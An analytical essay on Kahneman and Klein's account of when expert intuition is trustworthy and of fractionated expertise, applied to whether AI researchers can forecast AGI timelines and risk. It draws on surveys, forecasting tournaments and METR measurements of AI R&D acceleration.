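# Fractionated Expertise: Kahneman and Klein on Where Expert Intuition Fails

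## When expert intuition can be trusted

Psychologists use "intuition" to mean a judgment that comes to mind without conscious reasoning, such as a firefighter's feeling that a floor is about to give way or a recruiter's feeling, within minutes, that a candidate is right for the job. Both people may have twenty years of experience and be equally sure. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how far such judgments can be trusted, and in 2009 Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposite sides of the dispute, published a joint answer.

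Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Gary Klein had mostly studied experienced people whose intuition worked and ways to help organizations rely on it. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. In it they describe fractionated expertise, which means having real skill at some tasks within a profession and little or none at others. The idea bears on a current argument about whether people who are good at AI research are also good at judging when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

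The paper took six or seven years to write, and colleagues in both camps objected to the project. Its subtitle is "A Failure to Disagree" because Kahneman and Klein had expected to differ on many points but mostly agreed. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture, Kahneman recalled that they had agreed on where intuition works and where it fails, but that their basic attitudes had not changed. Klein still enjoyed stories of bureaucratic rules producing stupid mistakes, while Kahneman still enjoyed seeing smug experts fail.

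### Two traditions and their best evidence

Klein belongs to a research tradition called naturalistic decision making, which studies how experienced people decide well in real work. Its founding case is a 1986 study of fire commanders by Klein and two colleagues. The commanders usually thought of only one action, although the researchers had guessed they would narrow the choice to two because they had no time to list and compare all the options. They recognized the kind of fire they were facing, a plausible action came to mind, and they imagined carrying it out. If they imagined it going well, they acted. If they found a flaw, they adjusted the plan, and they moved on to the next most plausible action only if they could not easily fix the first.

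A later study in the same tradition found that some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which were then used in a training program. This is good evidence that the nurses were detecting real signs of infection, though Kahneman and Klein give no figure for false alarms.

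Kahneman's tradition, heuristics and biases, studies systematic errors in intuitive judgment. Its skepticism about experts goes back to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies that compared human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes ranging from academic success to violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

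Kahneman read Meehl in 1955, while serving in the Israeli army, and recognized the problem from his own work. One of his jobs was to assess candidates for officer training through field tests and an interview. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate and could predict their performance in training and combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. He was struck that these figures did not weaken his conviction about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity, meaning confidence in a judgment that its record of accuracy does not justify.

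These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two camps hold experts to different standards. Klein's colleagues mostly rely on peer judgment. If other firefighters agree that a fire would have spread less under a certain captain, that captain counts as an expert. Meehl used a much harder standard, the best formula that anyone could build from the available information. A clinician can be better than every novice on the ward and still be less accurate than the formula. But peer judgment can mislead. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) gives the example of an astrologer, who may reason consistently, even eloquently, and still predict nothing.

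### Intuition as recognition

Kahneman and Klein both accept an account of skilled intuition from Herbert Simon, who had studied chess masters. Simon and a colleague estimated that a master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 board patterns and so can see a good move without calculating every line of play. Simon concluded more generally that a cue in a situation lets an expert retrieve information from memory, and that this information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote. On this view, the nurse who senses an infection recognizes it the way anyone recognizes that a friend looks tired.

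If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only if the situation contains something to recognize and the person has had a chance to learn it.

Kahneman and Klein call the first condition validity, meaning that the links between the cues a person can observe and what happens next must be stable. A burning building very likely gives some sign before it collapses. Share prices are different, because if public information showed that a price was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed it up. So a fire commander's feeling about a building deserves more trust than a trader's feeling about a stock, however experienced the trader is. The expert need not be able to name the cues, just as a small child can tell dogs from cats without being able to say how.

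Learning the cues takes practice with quick, unambiguous feedback on each judgment. How much practice depends on the task. Learning to tell dogs from cats takes a modest number of examples, while becoming a chess master takes something like 10,000 hours. Weather forecasters can learn to judge the chance of rain accurately because they find out within a day whether it rained, and they do this for years. Larrick and Feiler cite a study in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had said 90%. People in general are typically right about 70% of the time when they report being 90% confident of a prediction. Unlike forecasters, a clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct.

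An environment can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. In poker, a player who makes the best available bet can still lose the hand. But the links between what a player can see and the odds of winning are stable, so players can learn them and do better over many hands. Kahneman and Klein therefore count poker as a high-validity environment, along with warfare. Skill requires such stable links, but it can develop even when luck affects the outcome.

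Feedback can also be quick and clear but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth coined the term wicked environment for a setting with misleading feedback, and took the best example from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. An early 20th-century doctor believed he could sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands between patients. The patients he picked out did fall ill, because he was infecting them. More practice would only have made him more confident. Hiring has a milder version of the same problem, because managers see how the people they hired turn out but almost never see how the rejected candidates would have done.

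### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein think that experts mostly cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions rest on skill, because of how unskilled intuitions arise.

Suppose people are told that Julie is about to graduate from college and could read fluently at age four, and are asked to guess her grade average. Most immediately think of a number about as impressive as her early reading. That number is too high, because early reading is only weakly related to college grades, and a sensible guess would be much closer to the average student's. People have answered an easier question, how precocious she was, and converted the answer into a grade average. This is a heuristic, a mental shortcut that often works well but sometimes produces large errors. The answer comes to mind as quickly and effortlessly as a chess master's move, and people can't tell the two kinds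 of intuition apart by how they feel.

An expert's confidence is also a weak guide to whether an intuition is right, because confidence tends to depend more on the consistency of the evidence than on its quality. Five reports that agree feel convincing even if all five repeat one unreliable source. In a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that people who can build a simple, coherent story feel confident whether or not it is well grounded. That probably explains the assessors' confidence in the officer assessments, where watching a candidate for a few hours gave them a vivid, coherent picture of the person that predicted very little about later performance.

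Kahneman and Klein recommend asking whether the environment is regular enough to learn and whether the expert has had the chance to learn it, rather than looking to the expert's state of mind. They differ on what to do with an intuition. Klein told the interviewers that a gut feeling is an important data point to examine deliberately. Kahneman preferred to hold intuition back until the information has been gathered, and was warier than Klein of experts facing unique or nearly unique problems.

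### Why formulas often win

Meehl's result has held up. In 2000 Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies, most in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with a formula or other mechanical rule. The formula or rule was more accurate than the human judges in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in 8.

Kahneman and Klein doubt that the formulas did better because clinicians overlooked strong cues. These studies contain no clear case in which a formula used a strong cue that clinicians had missed, and people are generally good at finding such cues when the feedback is accurate. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians, and their advantage lay in tasks where every cue is weak. Statistical analysis can detect a weak cue that a person would miss, and a formula gives that cue the same weight every time,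 whereas people often reach different conclusions when shown the same case twice.

A study from 1970 by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg isolates the effect of inconsistency. Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using a pool of 861 patients with known diagnoses. For each clinician he then fitted a formula that predicted *that clinician's own judgments* from the 11 test scales. In effect he split each judgment in two:

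judgment = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + e

Here the x's are the patient's test scores, the w's are the weights the clinician seemed to give them, and e is the part of the clinician's judgment that the weighted sum doesn't capture. On new cases, the formula without e was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, so the noise in e outweighed any subtle insight it contained.

Formulas are not a general replacement for experts, because building one requires a trustworthy list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases, and some assurance that conditions will not change. Bank lending meets these requirements well, but many of the questions people most want to ask experts do not.

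### Is long-range political forecasting impossible?

Kahneman and Klein apply their theory to long-term political forecasting with more confidence than the evidence supports. Starting in the late 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political and economic specialists for the probabilities of events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end without violence or whether a coup would remove Mikhail Gorbachev. By Kahneman and Klein's account, the specialists' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. They attribute the failure to the environment, writing that large historical developments are too complex to forecast and that "the task is simply impossible." They ask the reader to imagine that Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been conceived as girls. The century would have gone very differently, and nobody could say how. By the end of the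 paper, they group long-term political forecasting with stock picking as activities with approximately zero validity.

But Kahneman and Klein's own theory allows two explanations for an expert's failure. The environment may have no regularities to learn, or the expert may never have had the feedback needed to learn them. Political specialists rarely have anyone keep score of their predictions, so the second explanation was always possible. Tetlock's data also contained a hint that political events have some regularity. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that formal statistical models and even simple extrapolations of trends beat all the human forecasters. That is hard to reconcile with zero validity, since a formula needs some regularity to predict anything.

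The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, came close to testing the point directly. It won a forecasting tournament among five university groups that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test or a downgrade of Greek debt. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that the questions stayed open for about 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, using a version that runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

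Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analyzed 743 forecasters and 199 questions over two years. The average score was 0.30, where lower is better, against 0.53 for spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The differences between forecasters also lasted. The 100 best and 100 worst after the first 25 questions had closed stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament, which would not happen by luck. Some of the gap may reflect circumstances, since forecasters working in teams did better than those working alone, but training and teamwork together account for only a modest share of the variation.

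The project called the top 2% of each year's forecasters superforecasters. Their performance did not fall back toward the average in the second year, but by then the project had put them in elite teams, which may have hidden some decline. Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept the status from one year to the next.

These results weaken the argument that the world must be unpredictable because experts have failed to predict it. Political events do offer cues that people can learn to use when forecasting months ahead. Mellers and colleagues explain the forecasters' success with Kahneman and Klein's conditions: the forecasters answered an average of 121 questions each and saw their scores throughout. It is less clear that they were using skilled intuition. The most accurate forecasters tended to be those who revised their estimates most often, which looks more like patient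 work than a chess master's quick recognition of a good move.

A tournament of short-range questions cannot show that anyone can forecast ten years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) say that Tetlock's original project never showed forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, because it had no data on the question. They scored a small set of forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that ran 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. On which countries would become declared nuclear powers, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057, on the scale where 1 is the worst. The specialists also beat a rule that assumed the true base rate. On changes to national borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 to the non-specialists' 0.092.

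The samples were tiny, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list changed their nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The results are therefore thin support for long-range skill, but they are enough to show that "simply impossible" is too strong. They also suggest that whether experts have such skill depends on which long-range question they face.

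## Skilled at one task, unskilled at the next

An expert's skill can also vary from one task to the next within a single job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. They arrived at the idea through the work of the psychologist James Shanteau, who had reviewed the evidence about which professions perform well.

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts because they had studied different kinds. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. His review listed professions with good performance and professions with poor performance, and three professions appeared on both lists.

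| Good performance | On both lists | Poor performance |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |

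Kahneman and Klein wrote that "the fractionation of expertise is the rule, not an exception." Auditors, for instance, may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money customers owe a company, but much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Financial analysts may be able to tell whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Chess is one of the few exceptions, because a master never meets a genuinely new challenge, whereas people in most other jobs eventually do.

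The lists alone only modestly support such a general claim. Only three of the 21 professions appear on both, although a profession may be on only one list because researchers had tested only one of its tasks. The lists also describe professions rather than individuals. Physicians could have mixed results because some are good at one task and others are bad at another, even if no single physician is both. The auditor example does concern a difference in skill between two tasks in one job, but Kahneman and Klein's source for it is a personal communication from Shanteau.

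### How confidence spreads from one task to another

Fractionated expertise does harm mainly because people's confidence often doesn't rise and fall with their skill. The case of the financial analyst shows why confidence and skill can differ.

An analyst might follow a dozen companies, including a supermarket chain. She reads the chain's accounts, visits its stores and forecasts its sales for the next quarter, and a few months later the chain publishes the figure. After ten years of doing this for all twelve companies, she has compared nearly 500 forecasts with results. She has become good at forecasting sales, and her confidence in those forecasts is justified.

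A client then asks her whether to buy the chain's shares. She must now judge the share price as well as the company. If she correctly predicts that profits will grow by 10%, but other investors expected 15% and paid accordingly, the shares will probably fall. To help the client, she would have to know something that the price does not already reflect, and she will rarely learn that from public accounts and store visits.

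An answer will come to mind anyway. She knows the chain well and thinks highly of it, and "this is a strong company" turns easily into "these are good shares to own," much as Julie's early reading turned into a grade average. She can't tell from the answer itself that she reached it differently from her sales forecasts, so she is likely to feel about as sure of it as she does of them.

She will be slow to learn from experience, because it may take years to find out whether the shares were cheap, and in the meantime their price will move with interest rates, a rival's troubles and the mood of the market. She can take a rise as proof that she was right and explain a fall by saying that other investors have not caught on yet. Meanwhile, she makes another good sales forecast every quarter, which gives her more reason to think that she understands the company. Her clients see the same record and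 draw the same conclusion. Kahneman and Klein therefore think that the limits of a professional's skill are hard for both the professional and observers to find.

### Kahneman's professional and Klein's expert

Kahneman was thinking of professionals who know how to use their knowledge for one purpose and then try to use it for another. A psychotherapist may know a great deal about a patient, and an intelligence analyst about a conflict, and both may have had plenty of feedback that supports their confidence in short-term judgments. The feedback on their long-term failures, however, is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous." A therapist can see by the end of an hour whether a patient has calmed down, but may never hear how the patient was doing five years later.

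Kahneman thought this partly explained the illusion of validity. It can't be the whole explanation, because he had stayed confident in the officer assessments despite clear feedback.

Klein, by contrast, was thinking of someone who does the same task throughout a career but sometimes meets an unfamiliar case. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding. The firefighters are still putting out a fire, but they have not learned from earlier fires how this building will behave. Klein thinks that real experts often notice when a case is unfamiliar, and that noticing this is itself a sign of expertise. Some physicians, for example, are good at sensing that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category. They then stop relying on recognition and search deliberately for the diagnosis.

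Klein's examples involve experts facing a new case of a familiar task, while Kahneman's involve experts facing a new task, though they may know the case well. Kahneman and Klein present this as a difference in the examples that interested them and report no disagreement about the facts. I think the difference matters more than that, because the two kinds of example suggest different answers to a practical question.

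### Can experts tell where their skill ends?

An organization can rely on experts to say when they are out of their depth only if they usually notice; otherwise, somebody else has to check. Klein's examples support relying on the experts, while Kahneman's support having somebody else check. In *Strategic decisions*, their joint interview with McKinsey, Kahneman said that because people have expertise in some domains and not in others, they "don't know exactly where the boundaries of their expertise are." He was willing to trust surgeons on operations they had done many times, since they had learned what problems to expect.

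Kahneman and Klein argue that experts are better at noticing when something is wrong with a situation than when something is wrong with their own thinking. A fire commander recognizes that a fire is strange by comparing it with remembered fires, and the same ability makes the commander good at handling ordinary ones. People have no comparable ability to inspect their own intuitions.

Kahneman and Klein do not spell this out, but it follows that the ability to spot anomalies protects experts much better in Klein's cases than in Kahneman's. When the client asks about the shares, the analyst is looking at the same supermarket chain and the same accounts as last week, so nothing looks out of place. She could be very good at noticing strange companies and still not notice that the question has changed.

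The saying that true experts know when they don't know is not much help here either because, as Kahneman and Klein reply, nonexperts certainly do not. The analyst has a reputation as an expert, but her expertise is in sales, and she gives the client her opinion on share prices as a nonexpert.

Some professionals seem to know their limits. According to Kahneman and Klein, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to give judgments outside their competence. A structural engineer knows when to call in a chemical engineer, or another structural engineer who has worked with a different material. Kahneman and Klein link this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, and suggest that personal risk may help prevent overconfidence.

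That is plausible, but they cite no study for it, and there may be a simpler reason. The engineer's limits are easy to see because another specialist handles the work beyond them. An analyst who doubted her judgment of share prices would still have a client who wanted an answer, and she would have nobody to refer the client to, since on Kahneman and Klein's account nobody is good at picking individual stocks.

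### What direct tests have found

The cleanest test of fractionated expertise would score the same professionals on two tasks from their own work. The closest example in the 2009 paper is a study that Kahneman and Klein describe for another reason, as the first in Kahneman's tradition. In 1969 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked statisticians and research methodologists, including two authors of statistics textbooks, how many cases they would want for a study in various realistic situations. The participants relied on intuition, chose badly, and failed to apply rules they certainly knew. Researchers face this task all the time, yet these experts had poor statistical intuition despite their formal knowledge. But the evidence for their skill is their standing in the field, which is weaker than a second test score.

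A published study supports part of the weather example. In *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997) analyzed forecasters' predictions of temperature and precipitation. The forecasts were highly accurate, and the forecasters agreed closely with one another. They also beat an operational forecasting model and did about as well as a linear model, which is much better than most clinicians did in studies in Meehl's tradition. This is good evidence of skill at two tasks. The study did not cover hail forecasts, however, so the contrast with hail appears to depend on comparing separate pieces of research. Such a comparison can show that some kinds of weather are harder to forecast, but not that the same forecasters do one task well and another badly.

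The evidence on doctors, by contrast, is a large study of a task they do badly. For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned doctors who had just referred patients to one of five hospice programs in Chicago and asked how long each patient had to live. The doctors gave their best guesses to the researchers, not to the patients, so kindness should not have biased them. The analysis covered 343 doctors and 468 patients, and half of the patients died within 24 days.

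Christakis and Lamont counted an estimate as accurate if the patient's actual survival was within about a third of the predicted time. By that standard 20% of the estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, the predicted survival was 5.3 times the actual survival.

In *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer*, Zhong and Lynn object that this kind of standard can mislead when patients have very little time left. A family may not much mind if a doctor says four days and the patient lives for two. The objection has some force here, because the largest proportional errors were for patients who died within a month. But only 34% of the estimates met Christakis and Lamont's looser standard, which accepted any survival time from half to twice the prediction.

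Zhong and Lynn also point to SUPPORT, a study that asked physicians for the probability that a patient would survive two months and six months. Compared with a statistical model's estimates, the physicians' six-month estimates showed no clear bias toward optimism or pessimism. SUPPORT involved different patients and a different standard of comparison, so it doesn't overturn the Chicago result. But it raises the possibility that doctors are better at estimating the odds of survival than at predicting how long a patient will live, even though the two tasks are very similar.

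In the Chicago study, the most experienced quarter of the doctors were much less likely to err in either direction, after adjustment for other factors. This suggests that doctors can learn the signs of approaching death but that most learn them slowly, perhaps because they see too few cases. The typical doctor had cared for only five patients with the same diagnosis in the past year.

Doctors who knew the patient better, however, had higher odds of error. The odds of an unduly pessimistic estimate were 12% higher with each additional year a doctor had known the patient. Christakis and Lamont suggest that doctors with less contact may judge better because they are less personally invested in the outcome. I would expect such investment to make doctors too optimistic, though, not too pessimistic. Whatever the reason, the finding fits Kahneman's warning that knowing a lot about a patient can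 leave a professional no better at predicting what will happen to that patient.

The doctors declined to answer for only 18 of 504 patients. This is weak evidence that they were unaware of their limits, because a doctor can agree to guess on the telephone without trusting the guess, and Christakis and Lamont note that most doctors feel uncomfortable making prognoses. The study shows that the doctors performed poorly at one task, but it did not measure how well they diagnosed or treated patients, so readers have to judge their skill at other tasks from what they already believe about medicine.

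The long-range political forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored come closer to showing skill at one task and not another. Specialists had an edge in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Of the 34 forecasters in 1997, 11 classified themselves as specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists on borders and secession. They were told to claim a specialty only if they had written about it. The specialists' edge on proliferation shows in the average probabilities that forecasters gave for changes within 25 years. The proliferation figures also include the forecasters from 1988.

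| Forecasters and subject | Changes that happened | Changes that did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on proliferation | 72% | 9% |
| Others on proliferation | 52% | 13% |
| Specialists on borders | 37% | 14% |
| Others on borders | 41% | 14% |

The proliferation specialists were better than the others at predicting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which would not. They gave lower probabilities than the others when nothing happened, so their advantage did not come simply from predicting proliferation more often. The border specialists were no better than anyone else at distinguishing real changes from false alarms.

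Haste can't easily explain the difference. The proliferation and border specialists both worked at about one country a minute, which should have handicapped them equally, yet only the border specialists failed to beat the non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues find it more plausible that the underlying knowledge differs, because scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than what makes a border move. On that view, a professor who has written books on secession can be a real authority on it and still have learned little that helps to predict it.

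The 1997 forecasters answered both sets of questions, so the data could show whether the proliferation specialists lost their advantage on questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues do not report that comparison. They scored each group of specialists on its own subject, and a forecaster could belong to both groups. The difference they found between the two specialties makes fractionation within one person more likely but does not demonstrate it.

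Tetlock and colleagues did score the proliferation specialists on one related question, whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat over the next ten years. On average, the specialists put the chance at 5% and the other forecasters put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, as would anyone who gave a lower number, for good reasons or bad. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 to 0.73. A single outcome can't show whether their skill at predicting which countries would get the bomb extended to predicting its use, or whether they were just less worried.

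## Does skill at AI research extend to timelines and risk?

AI researchers get plenty of practice at predicting AI, though mostly over short periods. Before an experiment, they guess whether a change to a training method will help, and they find out within hours or weeks. After some years of this, many become good at knowing which experiments are worth running. If a journalist asks them for an AI timeline, a forecast of when machines will match humans at most kinds of work, an answer will come to mind, and it will concern the same systems they study every day. But their skill may not extend to this forecast, just as the financial analyst's skill at forecasting sales did not extend to share prices.

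### What kind of task a timeline is

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used the psychology of expertise to ask whether anyone should be expected to predict AI timelines well. They drew on Shanteau's review and on Kahneman and Klein's paper for a table of ten features that separate tasks experts do well from tasks they do badly. The only feature that clearly favored timeline prediction was that people expect some of the forecasts to be wrong.

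The worst problem is poor feedback. Someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 would have to wait 40 years to learn whether they were right, and most forecasters never find out. Making more forecasts doesn't help much, because a researcher who gives a hundred dates for human-level AI is still waiting for a single event, whereas a weather forecaster gets a result for each forecast.

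Decomposability, whether the forecaster can break the problem into parts, is more promising. A researcher can ask how fast computing power will grow, how much each increase will improve AI's abilities, and how much ability human work requires. Researchers can check the first two estimates against data every year. Armstrong and Sotala think that experts who work this way, or who make interim predictions to test themselves, deserve more trust. They found that surprisingly many did neither, and that some published predictions were based only on the author's feeling.

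How well people can predict AI also depends on what is still needed to build it. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind" (hard work and money) from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Managers often estimate a project's length well if they are not working on it themselves, and video games usually come out reasonably close to the announced date. Insight is much harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a then unproved conjecture, and mathematicians seldom tried to predict when someone would prove it. In AI, forecasters might not even know which insights were missing.

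A timeline based on grind is therefore only as reliable as the argument that grind is enough, and many forecasters didn't make that argument. They commonly argued that AI would arrive once computers could perform as many operations per second as the brain. Decades of steady growth supported the prediction about computing speed, but there was no comparable support for the claim that a computer that fast would be intelligent.

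### What 95 old predictions show

Armstrong and Sotala also analyzed past predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI, had collected 257 predictions going back to 1950, and 95 of them included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart, even among experts. Of the 62 predictions attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

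That conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, found that the public dataset did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and exactly 62 of its entries were labeled "expert authority." The label appears to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgment, either the predictor's own or someone else's. Sorting people by this label would have put AI researchers who gave arguments among the non-experts, and non-experts who relied on expert opinion among the experts. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups.

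Armstrong and Sotala both accept the correction. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND, still quotes the original finding without the correction as a reason to doubt expert forecasts.

Armstrong later divided the predictions by who had made them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a human's.

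| Who made the prediction | Put AI 10–25 years away | Put AI over 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse." AGI researchers gave the earliest dates, but their research may not have led them to this view, since people who already expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Survey results therefore depend on which experts are asked. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that in an earlier survey of 170 people working in AI, only 29 were among the field's 100 most cited authors.

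Several of Armstrong and Sotala's points still hold after the correction. Experts disagreed so widely that many of them must have been badly wrong, regardless of how the amateurs did. Armstrong thinks every group except "others" still favored dates 10 to 25 years away. The argument from task features did not depend on the spreadsheet. But the data no longer suggest that outsiders know as much about timelines as researchers do. Even the original comparison could not have shown that, because two groups can favor the same range of dates and still differ in accuracy.

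### Tasks by 2047, occupations by 2116

A much larger survey gives better evidence that researchers' dates are not skilled intuitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 they asked some of these researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116.

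An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, yet it was 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents were told in both questions to consider only what would be feasible. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

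Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Before answering about all occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the obstacles to mind. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The combined dates come from 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so they do not prove that any particular researcher held both views.

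A smaller change in wording also shifted the answers. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away on average. Those asked how likely this was by particular years gave answers that implied a date 34 years away. A chess master's view of a position would hardly change that much with the wording of the question. The researchers seem to have constructed an answer when asked, as people do when they guess Julie's grade average.

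Still, researchers were responding to what they saw. Their combined date for AI doing every task moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Even the more cautious wording produced an estimate of 34 years, less than the 37 years in the whole 2022 survey. These changes do not show that researchers responded by the right amount.

### Why outsiders may be no better

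These problems are no reason to prefer an outsider's prediction. An economist or a journalist gets no more feedback about the arrival of human-level AI than a researcher does, and usually knows less about the technology. Armstrong and Sotala likewise point out that every problem with expert opinion on timelines also applies to non-experts, whom people had no particular reason to trust in the first place. They suggest judging an outsider's prediction as if its author were unknown, perhaps by asking whether it would seem more convincing if it came from Warren Buffett or the Archbishop of Canterbury.

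Superforecasters are the obvious alternative, but they usually lack the researchers' technical knowledge. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each kind of expertise on this question.

AI progress may also have regularities that researchers can learn from. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an earlier paper on expert forecasts, acknowledges that nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, but says long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular." Many small advances can add up to a smooth trend even if each comes as a surprise. The paper mentions similar trends in computer vision and game playing.

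Newer measurements support this. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. They also cite work by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete half the time doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human professional. Trends like these give AI research some validity in Kahneman and Klein's sense, and a researcher who predicted the next year's results each year would get useful feedback.

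But a steady trend helps a formula predict at least as much as it helps an expert's intuition. Anyone can extend a line on a graph, and in Tetlock's early data simple extrapolations beat all the human forecasters. A researcher's knowledge matters more for judging what the line means. A seven-month doubling time implies a date when agents will manage month-long software projects, but it doesn't show whether those agents could also run a business or discover a new drug, or whether that would take an insight nobody has had. Researchers have had less feedback on this judgment than on any other part of the forecast.

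### When AI speeds up its own development

Even a well-measured trend can become a poor predictor if the process behind it changes. AI now does part of the work of AI research, so past progress may affect the speed of future progress.

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on an eleven-week investigation at the company that makes the Claude models. The report estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and sees no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The twofold estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9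 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

Suppose a milestone was eight years away at the old pace of progress. At 1.1 times that pace, it would take more than seven years. At twice the pace, it would take four. If the pace starts at double and doubles again every year, developers will make two years' worth of the old progress in the first year and four in the second, and will reach the milestone early in the third. Cotra (2026) considers a more extreme case in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, within a year.

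Long experience of the old pace does not help much in choosing between these possibilities. Researchers would be like Klein's firefighters in the damaged skyscraper. If Klein is right, they may be among the first to notice that something has changed. They would then have good reason to stop relying on the old trend, but not a basis for estimating how fast the new one will be.

Insiders have an advantage here because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

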